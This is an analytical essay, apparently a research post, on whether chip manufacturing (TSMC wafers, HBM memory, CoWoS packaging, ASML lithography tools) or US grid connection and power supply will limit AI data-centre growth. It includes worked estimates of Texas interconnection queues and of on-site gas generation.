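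Patel also says in the interview that the phone and computer industries have no more capacity to give up. This is hard to reconcile with his own firm's forecast, in which the non-AI share of N3 falls from about 40 to 14 percent in a year. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that revenue from phone chips grew 10 percent from the second to the third quarter and still made up 21 percent of TSMC's revenue. Revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, grew 22 percent.

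### The extra chips would also need memory

Memory makers could supply the HBM for these extra Rubin processors by cutting production of ordinary memory (DRAM), but each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of DRAM. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation in Rubin.

Consumer devices are again the obvious source of extra memory capacity. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent fall in shipments would free memory equal to nearly 80 percent of HBM demand in 2026. But that figure counts bits of ordinary memory. If HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit, the same wafers would meet only about 27 percent of that year's HBM demand, and if it needs four times the area, only 20 percent. In the firm's base case, consumer shipments fall by 10 to 15 percent. A 10 percent fall would free enough wafer area for about 11 percent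 of HBM demand, and Chiam and colleagues believe memory makers had already planned for a decline of this size.

Patel is more pessimistic about consumers. He expects phone sales to drop from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027, as higher memory prices make phones more expensive. Even if phone sales halved, less than half of the memory used in phones would be freed, because sales would fall most for cheap models, which have little memory.

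Memory makers have had less reason to switch production to HBM since ordinary memory became as profitable. New factories would help more, but Patel says the memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost none for three or four years. They took months to respond when prices recovered, and a factory takes about two years to build, so he expects little new output before late 2027 or 2028. By May 2026, all three HBM suppliers were effectively sold out. Epoch AI cites reports that customers had offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines.

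One HBM supplier cannot easily replace another, either, because HBM must pass tests with each new processor before a chip designer will buy it. Nvidia approved three HBM4 suppliers in June 2026, but early estimates in TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) still put SK Hynix's share of the supply for Rubin at 60 to 70 percent. For a memory maker competing for orders, approval may now matter more than capacity, as TechSoda concludes. But approval limits the total supply of AI chips only if it leaves usable capacity idle, and an industry that has sold all its HBM has little idle capacity. Demanding specifications do reduce supply, because Nvidia wants HBM4 to run at a speed that manufacturers struggle to reach with acceptable yields. Chiam and colleagues report that Micron was behind the other two suppliers.

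Replacing HBM with ordinary memory would leave most of an AI chip's processor idle, waiting for data. Patel compares how much data each type can move through the same length of the processor's edge, where all connections must leave the chip. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory has room for 64 to 128 lines at up to 8 billion bits a second each, or 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. Ordinary memory therefore moves data 20 to 40 times more slowly, although it fits three or four times as many bits on a wafer.

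A developer could accept this for work that is not urgent. Patel objects that few customers want it. He thinks Anthropic could sell a half-speed version of its model for a quarter or a fifth of the price, and he infers from its decision not to that demand is weak. That inference is based on one company, and a severe enough shortage might make a slower version worth selling. Software that needs less memory traffic would also make slower memory more useful.

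### Packaging follows the wafers

SemiAnalysis reported in March 2026 that the packaging shortage was easing but would not turn into a glut, because TSMC sizes its CoWoS packaging capacity to match the number of N3 wafers it can make. Packaging can therefore stay nearly full for years without limiting production.

Later reports are mixed on whether the CoWoS shortage is easing. TechSoda cites estimates by the research firm TrendForce that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would shrink from 20 percent in early 2026 to 10 percent by the end of the year. But in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). He was answering a question about a competing product from Intel, and he had a strong incentive to say that TSMC's own lines were full. In September, Chen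 (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found that TSMC's 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity were all in short supply. By October, TSMC was reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by 20 percent (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

Packaging capacity still grew fast. TrendForce estimated that it would reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, above the 90,000 to 110,000 that Epoch AI had taken from earlier reports. The midpoint of TrendForce's range would mean about ninefold growth in three years. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, cites market talk of a further jump, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives a target of 260,000 by 2028. Packaging equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive, so packaging can respond much faster than memory or logic.

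### Patel's estimate of the lithography limit

Every advanced logic or memory factory depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) tools. These tools use light of very short wavelength to project the finest patterns onto a wafer. Patel argues that they will be the binding constraint on AI chips by 2028 or 2029, and he calculates how many chips they allow.

He begins with a gigawatt of Rubin capacity, which needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers. The 3-nanometre wafers therefore need 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Memory must account for most of the remaining 0.9 million, or roughly five passes per memory wafer.

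One tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. In a year it completes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes

so a gigawatt takes 2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools working for a year. Patel rounds this to 3.5. He counts 250 to 300 tools already in use and expects ASML to ship 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the world's total to some 700, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

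Patel admits that the 200-gigawatt limit assumes every EUV tool is used for AI, which will not happen. If half the machine time went to phones, computers and ordinary servers, the limit would be about 100 gigawatts. He also ignores improvements in the tools, although he says that ASML has more than doubled their capabilities over the years and is raising the power of their light source. An average of 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 would raise the limit by a third. Doubling the memory in each gigawatt of chips would lower it to about 145 gigawatts, because each gigawatt would need about 2.8 million passes instead of 2 million. This is plausible, since SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to have about four times the HBM of Rubin, although it will also use more logic and power.

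Patel thought that even a very aggressive expansion would raise ASML's production to only a little over 100 EUV tools a year by the end of the decade. That forecast was out of date within months. In July, ASML (2026) planned capacity for about 65 standard EUV tools in 2026 and 30 percent more in 2027, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* translates this into 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

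The faster expansion changes the result less than one might expect. The table below assumes 275 tools before 2026, shipments at ASML's planned capacity including the unconfirmed increase for 2028, and 110 tools a year after that. The last column is an illustration that starts from Patel's 20 gigawatts for the United States in 2026 and doubles every year.

| End of year | EUV tools | Limit if all work for AI (GW a year) | Limit if half do | Additions that double yearly (GW) |
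|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 340 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 2027 | 425 | 125 | 65 | 40 |
| 2028 | 535 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| 2029 | 645 | 190 | 95 | 160 |
| 2030 | 755 | 225 | 110 | 320 |

Demand reaches the limit in 2028 with half the tools, and between 2029 and 2030 with all of them. Patel's timing therefore still holds with corrected inputs, provided that additions double each year. Making every tool a third faster would postpone the limit by only about five months, while slower growth would postpone it much more.

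AI chip production would continue after the limit was reached. EUV tools last for many years and each year's shipments add to the total, so in this example the number of tools still grows by 17 percent in 2030. Annual additions in gigawatts would stop doubling and grow at close to that rate, unless AI took a larger share of the machine time. Compute could grow faster, because newer chips do more work per watt.

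Charging more would not easily let ASML build more EUV tools, because its own supply chain limits production. The tools behind a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion, so AI companies would willingly pay several times the current price. In the production function, the shadow price of an EUV tool could rise far above what ASML charges. But each tool needs about 18 mirrors made by the German company Carl Zeiss. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work, and training more takes years. Patel also thinks that suppliers at each step plan for less growth than their customers want, because they have lived through earlier busts.

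ASML's customers have since tried to close that gap. Gore-Langton reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) that customers keep raising their estimates of how many machines they will need. ASML now expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in both 2027 and 2028 and is considering a larger expansion, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

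### Other factories and older processes

Packaging has the best substitutes. Intel's EMIB process also joins logic to HBM, and Google and Amazon have begun to use it for some of their chips. TSMC has sent CoWoS work to outside packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor, and Nvidia used Amkor for H200 chips meant for China. The largest packages may be harder to move to other suppliers. TSMC says it knows of no other company mass-producing packages as big as its own, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. A chip in an Intel package still needs a logic die and HBM, so more packaging helps only while packaging is the bottleneck.

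Logic chips have fewer alternative suppliers. Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered the supply chain for Nvidia's data-centre products. Intel's factories have political support in Washington. But Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below. If AI companies took every advanced wafer made elsewhere, they would gain the equivalent of only 11 percent of TSMC's output.

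Older manufacturing processes are a bigger potential source of extra compute. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, performs about 300 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit format, while a much newer Blackwell chip performs only a little over three times as many. Factories that make 7-nanometre wafers could therefore add a lot of compute if customers accepted somewhat worse chips.

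Dylan Patel answered that raw arithmetic understates the difference. A large model runs on many chips. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and roughly a tenth of that between racks. A model needs more chips if they are weaker, so it uses the slow connections more often. As evidence, he said Blackwell runs some models about 20 times faster than Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, when users want quick answers.

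This example partly weakens his case. As he acknowledged, Hopper and Blackwell come from the same process generation, so most of that gain must come from better design and networking. Engineers could bring some of it to a new 7-nanometre chip. He did not rule out a return to older processes if compute became valuable enough. But chips made that way would cost more to run and need more electricity for the same work, which would move part of the shortage from wafers to power. They would also need HBM, like any other AI chip.

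TSMC is instead converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to N3 and shifting work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. This raises N3 output sooner than a new building would, but reduces the supply of 5-nanometre wafers.

### Capacity on order for 2027 and 2028

TSMC used to stop expanding a process once it had reached its planned capacity. It made an exception for N3 because it could not meet demand. 张 lists the new factories and the dates when TSMC expects volume production:

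| N3 factory | Volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC also plans to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027, which will let phone makers move to that node. In the meantime, it is trying to get more wafers from its existing lines. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, reported N3 output of up to 175,000 wafers a month in June. That figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a hardware news site, but if it is correct, output would be about 30 percent above Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025.

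The immediate obstacle for both logic and memory is a lack of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where factories install their equipment. Patel expects clean rooms to limit production through 2027 and lithography tools to become the limit later. The two shortages may overlap, since TSMC already described the supply of equipment as tight in October 2026. Euronext reported in July that customers had booked nearly all of ASML's expanded EUV capacity through 2027, and that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were expanding alongside TSMC.

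TSMC expects the shortage to get worse before it improves. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that in October the company forecast tighter supply in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC had sent staff to check on American data centres and their power supply, and had examined its customers' finances, and it still found more demand than it could meet. A manufacturer that has to pay for its factories years in advance has a strong reason to get this right, although the statement also reassured investors on a day when Asian chip shares were falling.

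TSMC's spending shows the same pattern, with a delay. The company raised its 2026 revenue growth forecast to 44 percent but left that year's capital budget unchanged at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts' average forecast for 2027 capital spending is about $75 billion. Little of that money will produce wafers before 2028 or later.

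Logic and memory are therefore both likely to be tight in 2027, for similar reasons. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, the memory makers were still recovering from their 2023 losses, and both need at least two years to build a factory. AI companies made up for part of the delay by using N3 wafers that would have gone to phone and computer makers. SemiAnalysis forecasts that they will have taken most of those wafers just as the first new factories begin production.

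## What grid connection queues measure

In the United States, a large new data centre usually has to wait for permission to connect to the grid. The length of this waiting list, called the interconnection queue, is by itself a poor measure of how short of power AI is, though people often cite it as evidence. In Texas alone, large electricity users had requested more than 438 gigawatts by mid-2026, nearly five times the most the state's grid has ever supplied at once, but developers will never build most of those projects.

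Grid connection has two queues, which are easy to confuse. The generator queue measures how much new supply developers have proposed from power plants and batteries, and the large-load queue measures how much new demand they have proposed from data centres, factories and cryptocurrency miners.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy report, states that utilities typically take four to six years to approve a connection for new generation. The figure comes from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study of power plants. It helps estimate how soon new supply can reach the grid, but not how long a data centre waits to use existing supply.

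### From application to connection

A power plant's developer enters the queue by filing a request with the grid operator and paying a deposit. The operator then studies how the plant would affect the network. According to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), these studies establish which upgrades the grid needs before the plant can connect, and they assign the cost. The developer can then withdraw or sign an interconnection agreement, the contract it needs to connect. Projects also fail after signing, because the developer still has to find land, permits, equipment, finance and a buyer for the power.

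Large users go through similar steps. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, used to study their requests one at a time. Each new project could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it, and the repeated work delayed everyone. In June 2026 Texas approved a new process that studies all eligible projects of 75 megawatts or more together. ERCOT (2026) published this schedule for the first group, called Batch Zero:

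| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Developers submit technical studies and documents | July 10, 2026 |
| ERCOT decides which projects qualify | August 7, 2026 |
| ERCOT tells each project how much power the grid can reliably deliver | Spring 2027 |
| Developers post financial security and prove control of the site | Second quarter of 2027 |
| ERCOT publishes the final plan for new transmission lines | Autumn 2027 |

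Developers do not have to post financial security until almost a year after they apply. Until then, a place in the queue costs very little compared with a data centre, so many projects will probably drop out when the security is due. A project's allocation becomes firm only once the developer has signed an agreement and made its financial commitments, according to *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, lli-radar's independent guide to the rules.

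### Power plants waiting to supply the grid

The newest edition of Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up*, published in July 2026, covers grids with about 98 percent of US generating capacity. The American Public Power Association summarises its main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Capacity waiting at the end of 2025 | 2,061 GW |
| Peak, at the end of 2023 | nearly 2,600 GW |
| Capacity withdrawn during 2025 | more than 750 GW |
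| Median time from request to signed agreement | well over 3 years |
| Median time from request to operation | more than 5 years |
| Capacity requested in 2000–2020 that was operating by the end of 2025 | 13% |
| Capacity requested in 2000–2020 that developers had withdrawn | 75% |

If 13 percent of the current queue reaches operation, it will add about 270 gigawatts of capacity. A second estimate starts from the 536 gigawatts that already have a draft or signed agreement. More than 40 percent of projects have withdrawn even after signing, and at that rate fewer than 320 gigawatts would remain. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that the generator queue overstates future supply by a factor of six or more. Solar and batteries make up about three-quarters of the queue, and neither can deliver its full capacity around the clock.

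The queue has shrunk recently, which can mean faster connections or less future supply, and the total does not distinguish between them. Federal rules adopted in 2023 (Order 2023) introduced group studies, deposits and penalties for withdrawal. In August, S&P Global (2026) reported that California's queue had halved in three years, from 363 to 182 gigawatts, as the grid operator there tightened its rules. If most of the projects that left were speculative, the grid lost little. But a separate report from S&P Global (2026) also attributes the falling share of renewables to the early end of federal tax credits, which may have stopped plants that developers would otherwise have built. Gas capacity in the queue meanwhile rose 86 percent in 2025.

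Even the total capacity in the queues is uncertain. For June 2026, S&P Global counted 1,740 gigawatts, while *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks connection requests, counted 1,919 gigawatts. The company also found that waiting times had started to fall. One of its summer updates gives a median of 4.7 years from request to operation, but for only 19 projects. That median covers only finished plants, so it leaves out developers who gave up because the wait was too long.

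### Large users waiting for power

Requests in Texas have grown much faster than anyone could build data centres.

| Date | Large-load requests to ERCOT |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 GW |
| November 2025 | 226 GW |
| Early April 2026 | more than 410 GW |
| Mid-2026 | more than 438 GW |

The first two figures come from Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. In early March, cancellations had slightly reduced the queue, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). Within weeks, it passed 410 gigawatts, largely because of requests submitted by the utility Oncor, as RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) reports. Demand for computing in Texas is unlikely to have changed that much in a month.

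The power in use is about a hundredth of the amount in the queue. ERCOT (2026) reported in its July 2026 overview that it had approved 9.5 gigawatts of large loads to start drawing power, and that the individual peaks of those loads added up to 4.4 gigawatts. An independent tally of ERCOT's figures, lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, gives 9.0 and 3.9 gigawatts for March. Approvals and observed use therefore each rose by only about half a gigawatt in four months.

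Approvals were coming slowly, yet users were drawing less than half of the power ERCOT had already approved. Some gap is normal, because operators fill a new data centre in stages. But something other than ERCOT's permission, such as construction, electrical equipment or chips, must have been holding up the approved sites that were still idle.

PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, has no single queue comparable to ERCOT's because large users there have applied to their local utilities. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) cites contracts for 40 gigawatts of new data centres in northern Virginia, the largest cluster in PJM's territory, or about eight times the area's existing data-centre load. A contract is a stronger commitment than a request, but 40 gigawatts is twice what Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected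 the whole United States to add in 2026.

### Why the total is too high

A developer that needs one site often applies for several, so grid operators in different regions may each count the same future data centre. *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (Energy Central) describes many Texas requests as apparent "phantom" loads from large technology companies comparing locations.

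Congestion makes this worse. Suppose each application has an independent chance p of approval in time. To have a 90 percent chance of at least one approval, a developer needs about

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

applications. At p = 0.5, three or four are enough. If longer waits reduce p to 0.25, the developer needs eight. The queue then more than doubles although nobody has planned another data centre. A growing queue can thus be a symptom of the queue itself. Unlike a fishery's catch rate, it exaggerates a shortage instead of hiding it.

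Chip supply provides a check on the Texas total. Data centres account for nearly 90 percent of it, or roughly 390 gigawatts. Dylan Patel's lithography arithmetic, updated with ASML's expansion plans, allows enough AI chips for about 385 gigawatts worldwide from 2026 through 2028, even if every EUV tool makes nothing else. The Texas data centres would need all of those chips. Some requests are for later years, but when the queue stood at about 200 gigawatts, most projects aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*.

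The queue can also understate demand. A project that builds its own power plant may leave the queue or ask for a smaller connection, and a company that expects a long wait may never apply. These omissions are probably much smaller than the duplicate requests in Texas, but they mean the queue can shrink without power becoming easier to get.

### From 450 gigawatts to a likely load

ERCOT's own screening gives a first estimate of how much of the queue is serious. In its June report, ERCOT (2026) put the requests at over 450 gigawatts and expected over 100 gigawatts to qualify for Batch Zero. The likely load from that batch is

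L = E · c · u

where E is the eligible capacity, c the share that developers go on to build, and u the share of the approved power that the finished sites draw at their peak.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 450 GW | 450 GW | 450 GW |
| Eligible for Batch Zero (E) | 100 GW | 100 GW | 100 GW |
| Share built (c) | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of approved power drawn (u) | 46% | 60% | 80% |
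| Likely load | 18 GW | 36 GW | 64 GW |
| As a share of all requests | 4% | 8% | 14% |

The middle value for c comes from power plant projects, slightly less than 60 percent of which are completed once they have a signed agreement. The low value for u is the ratio ERCOT observed in July, when many approved sites were still filling up. The other shares are guesses. Projects that miss Batch Zero can apply to later batches, so the estimate doesn't cover everything Texas will ever connect.

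Even the low case is four times what the large loads drew in July 2026 and a fifth of the state's record demand. So at least 85 percent of the requests may not be real, but the rest is still very hard to serve. Utilities are also planning for substantial growth. CenterPoint, which serves the Houston area, expected about 14 gigawatts of its customers' projects to be eligible for Batch Zero and its total load to grow 50 percent by the end of 2029 (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas' 'Batch Zero' large-load interconnection*).

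### Overbuilding and delay

Lovins warned in May 2025 that inflated forecasts could lead utilities and investors to overbuild by hundreds of billions of dollars. He cited a precedent from 1999, when the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020, and companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. He thought developers would never build many of the proposed data centres, and he called the 99 gigawatts then requested in Texas "staggering".

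Lovins's warning about requests looks even more justified now that the total has more than quadrupled. ERCOT's standard method produced a long-term forecast of 368 gigawatts in April 2026, which few people in the industry found credible. Texas regulators declined to plan on that basis and told ERCOT to use only the most advanced projects in Batch Zero, which makes the overbuilding he feared less likely.

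His doubts about AI's demand for electricity have held up less well. He estimated that AI used an average of about 3.3 gigawatts worldwide in 2023, while OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2025. Record demand on the Texas grid is weak evidence about AI. Demand peaked at 91.1 gigawatts in July 2026, 9.4 gigawatts above the peak of the previous July, but the large loads that ERCOT had approved drew only 4.4 gigawatts in total. Even if all of them had started within the year, they would explain less than half of the increase.

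The strongest evidence for real delays concerns particular steps. ERCOT reports that developers can now build power plants and large-load projects faster than it can study and approve the lines to serve them. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that US transmission projects took more than ten years on average, that a gigawatt-scale data centre took up to two years to build, and that American-made grid components took about three years to arrive. Anthropic has an interest in stressing the delays because it wants faster permits, but its transmission figure comes from outside research.

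Claims about cancelled projects are harder to assess. In *Power Is the First AI Policy*, Kennedy (2026) wrote in June that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 already faced delays or cancellations, and that the bottleneck was power hardware. Kennedy names no source for the figure and does not separate delays from cancellations. The difference matters a lot because capacity delayed by a year would still be available in 2027. A company whose site is cancelled can also send its chips to another site if that site has power. Kennedy also says, without naming a source, that the utility AEP Ohio has paused all new data-centre connections. Neither claim should count for much without a source.

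Speculative requests contribute to both overbuilding and delay. They inflate the forecasts that utilities might build for and take up engineers' time while serious projects wait. Removing them could therefore help data centres connect sooner, even if the grid had no more power to supply.

### Changes to the rules

Most of the new rules aim to do that. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider national rules for connecting large loads. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* lists his proposals: standard deposits, proof that a project is ready, penalties for withdrawal, provisions for users willing to cut their demand, and a requirement that large users pay the full cost of grid upgrades they cause.

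FERC received nearly 200 sets of comments, according to the energy research group RMI. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or change them, instead of issuing one national rule. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, estimates that a full rulemaking would have taken two to five years, while the orders had deadlines of 30 and 60 days. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) explains that FERC questioned whether PJM's rules adequately covered how large users apply, how PJM studies them, and who pays for upgrades. The orders do not apply to ERCOT, which is largely outside federal jurisdiction.

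Texas had already acted through Senate Bill 6, which lets ERCOT require large users to reduce their consumption when the grid is under stress (ERCOT, 2025). An early test of the law involved a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm of about the same size. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* reports that regulators approved the arrangement on six conditions, the most disputed being mandatory cuts during grid emergencies.

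On August 3, 2026, four days before ERCOT was due to decide which projects qualified for Batch Zero, Governor Greg Abbott halted data-centre approvals until the state had audited the projects. The audit covered 250 to 300 projects with 200 gigawatts of demand (ABC13, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that it could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT aimed to finish by December. State environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data-centre permits by mid-November (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

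The various changes have quite different effects on how much power data centres can use.

| Change | Effect on the queue | Effect on usable capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits, withdrawal penalties and proof of site control | Speculative projects leave sooner | None |
| Studying projects in batches | Fewer repeated studies | None until someone builds the planned lines |
| Charging large users for upgrades | Discourages weaker projects | Pays for new lines, which take years |
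| Audits such as the one in Texas | Removes some projects and delays others | None |
| Fast tracks for selected power plants | Moves those plants ahead of others | Brings supply forward if they are more likely to be built |
| Emergency cuts under Senate Bill 6 | Little | Lets existing plants support more users, since some can stop in an emergency |
| Connections for users who accept interruption | Moves flexible users ahead of others | Lets existing lines carry more outside the busiest hours |

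Interruptible connections make the most difference in the short term. Under the Batch Zero rules, a data centre can connect before all the new lines are ready if it lets ERCOT reduce its power when the local grid is congested. Customers who build their own generation can also get a larger connection, because they need less from the grid.

Suppose local lines can carry 1,000 megawatts. Existing users need 950 megawatts for 200 hours a year and at most 700 the rest of the time. A new data centre guaranteed uninterrupted power could connect only 50 megawatts. If it accepted interruptions, it could connect 300 megawatts and drop to 50 during those 200 hours. It would lose about 2 percent of its electricity over the year in exchange for a connection six times as large. Since the chips cost far more than the power, an operator would probably accept this even though some chips would sit idle during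 the cuts.

But data centres that run around the clock use up the spare capacity outside busy hours, and after that more load requires new lines and power plants. In this example, a second data centre of the same size would fill the lines in many ordinary hours, so it would have to accept much longer interruptions or wait for new lines. Demand on the whole Texas grid ranged from 51 to 91 gigawatts in July 2026, so the spare capacity is large, although some of it falls at night when solar panels produce nothing.

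## Power built outside the queue

A developer that cannot get a large enough grid connection in time can build its own power plant at the data centre or contract for the output of a plant that already exists. The industry calls on-site power "behind the meter" because the generators sit on the customer's side of the grid meter. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) expect on-site plants to power about 3 gigawatts of computing equipment in the United States by the end of 2026.

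AI as a whole uses far more. Its data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Dylan Patel says over 70 percent of AI data centres are in the United States, so the American share was probably about 21 gigawatts.

Forecasts of AI power demand in the United States have risen quickly. In July 2025 Anthropic expected US AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. A month later *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, forecast more than 50 gigawatts by 2030. Its starting estimate of 5 gigawatts for 2025 now looks much too low. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks the total could reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues.

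SemiAnalysis's forecasts are higher still. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that the US will add 21 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030 alone, and that on-site power will supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Most on-site plants burn natural gas. Combined-cycle plants are the cheapest to run. In these, a large gas turbine generates electricity and its hot exhaust makes steam for a second turbine. Smaller turbines usually run without the steam stage. Some, called aeroderivatives, are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. Reciprocating engines work like car engines but can be over 14 metres long. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it.

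Most of the figures below come from Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*.

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery and installation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbines, combined cycle | about $1,500 | 3–4 years or more for the turbine; about 2 years to build | over 60% |
| Aeroderivative turbines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months; 2–4 weeks to install | about 33–40% |
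| Small industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | about 33–40% |
| Reciprocating engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months; larger ones take up to 10 months to install | better than small turbines at part load |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | weeks to install | about 49–57% |

Pandey and colleagues state that a combined cycle gets 50 to 80 percent more electricity than a small turbine from the same fuel. Small turbines therefore burn at least 50 percent more gas for the same output.

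Plants built from small generators need less spare capacity. An on-site plant has no grid to fall back on, so it needs enough extra generators to cover one failure while another unit is under repair. For a 200-megawatt data centre, Pandey and colleagues suggest nine 30-megawatt turbines, which is 35 percent more capacity than the load. A plant built around one 400-megawatt turbine might need a second one on standby. Pandey and colleagues observe that buyers mostly choose whichever supplier can deliver on time, and a plant in Ohio for Meta combines five kinds of turbine and engine.

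### Solar power and existing plants

Solar panels with batteries need no gas pipeline and have no exhaust. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) proposes an off-grid design that gets 90 percent of its electricity from the sun and 10 percent from gas. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, supplying the solar share of a steady one-gigawatt load would take about 3.6 gigawatts of panels. This design would save a great deal of fuel, but batteries typically discharge within hours, so it might still need enough gas generators to carry the whole load through several dark days.

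Ordinary short-circuit protection may also be unreliable with off-grid solar. During a short circuit, a turbine or engine delivers five to ten times its normal current, which trips the breaker. The electronics that connect solar panels and batteries deliver only about 1.2 to 2 times their normal current. Extra equipment can solve this problem, but it adds to the cost.

Contracting with an existing power plant avoids the need to build a new one. Amazon has a 20-year agreement for a 1,200-megawatt data centre beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, although it will not reach full capacity until 2032. In May 2026 Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant in Freestone County and a 760-megawatt data centre. These deals add no generation and take power that other customers were using, so the approved plants must be able to return their full output to the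 grid within 30 minutes in an emergency.

### Shackelford County, from order to operation

In October 2025, OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle ordered a 2.3-gigawatt gas plant for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas. It was the largest order for on-site gas generation at the time. The campus will hold 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, so the plant is 64 percent larger than the computing load. Most of the difference covers cooling on the hottest days, for which Texas sites usually allow 40 to 50 percent. Spare generators account for another 10 to 17 percent.

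The supplier, VoltaGrid, is using more than 500 reciprocating engines of 4.25 megawatts each. If each engine needs a service every 2,000 running hours, a fleet of that size needs about 40 services a week. VoltaGrid also pairs its engines with synchronous condensers, heavy spinning machines that steady the supply when the load changes suddenly. AI training causes severe changes of this kind. At Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, power demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, and xAI had to install 150 megawatts of batteries.

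In September 2026, about eleven months after the order, Holbrook and colleagues reported that the Shackelford campus was about to start operating. Factory orders for engines normally take longer than that to arrive, so VoltaGrid had probably reserved many of them already. A first start does not mean all 500 engines are running. Even so, the campus got its first power much sooner than a new power plant could have joined the Texas grid.

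### What a developer can afford to pay

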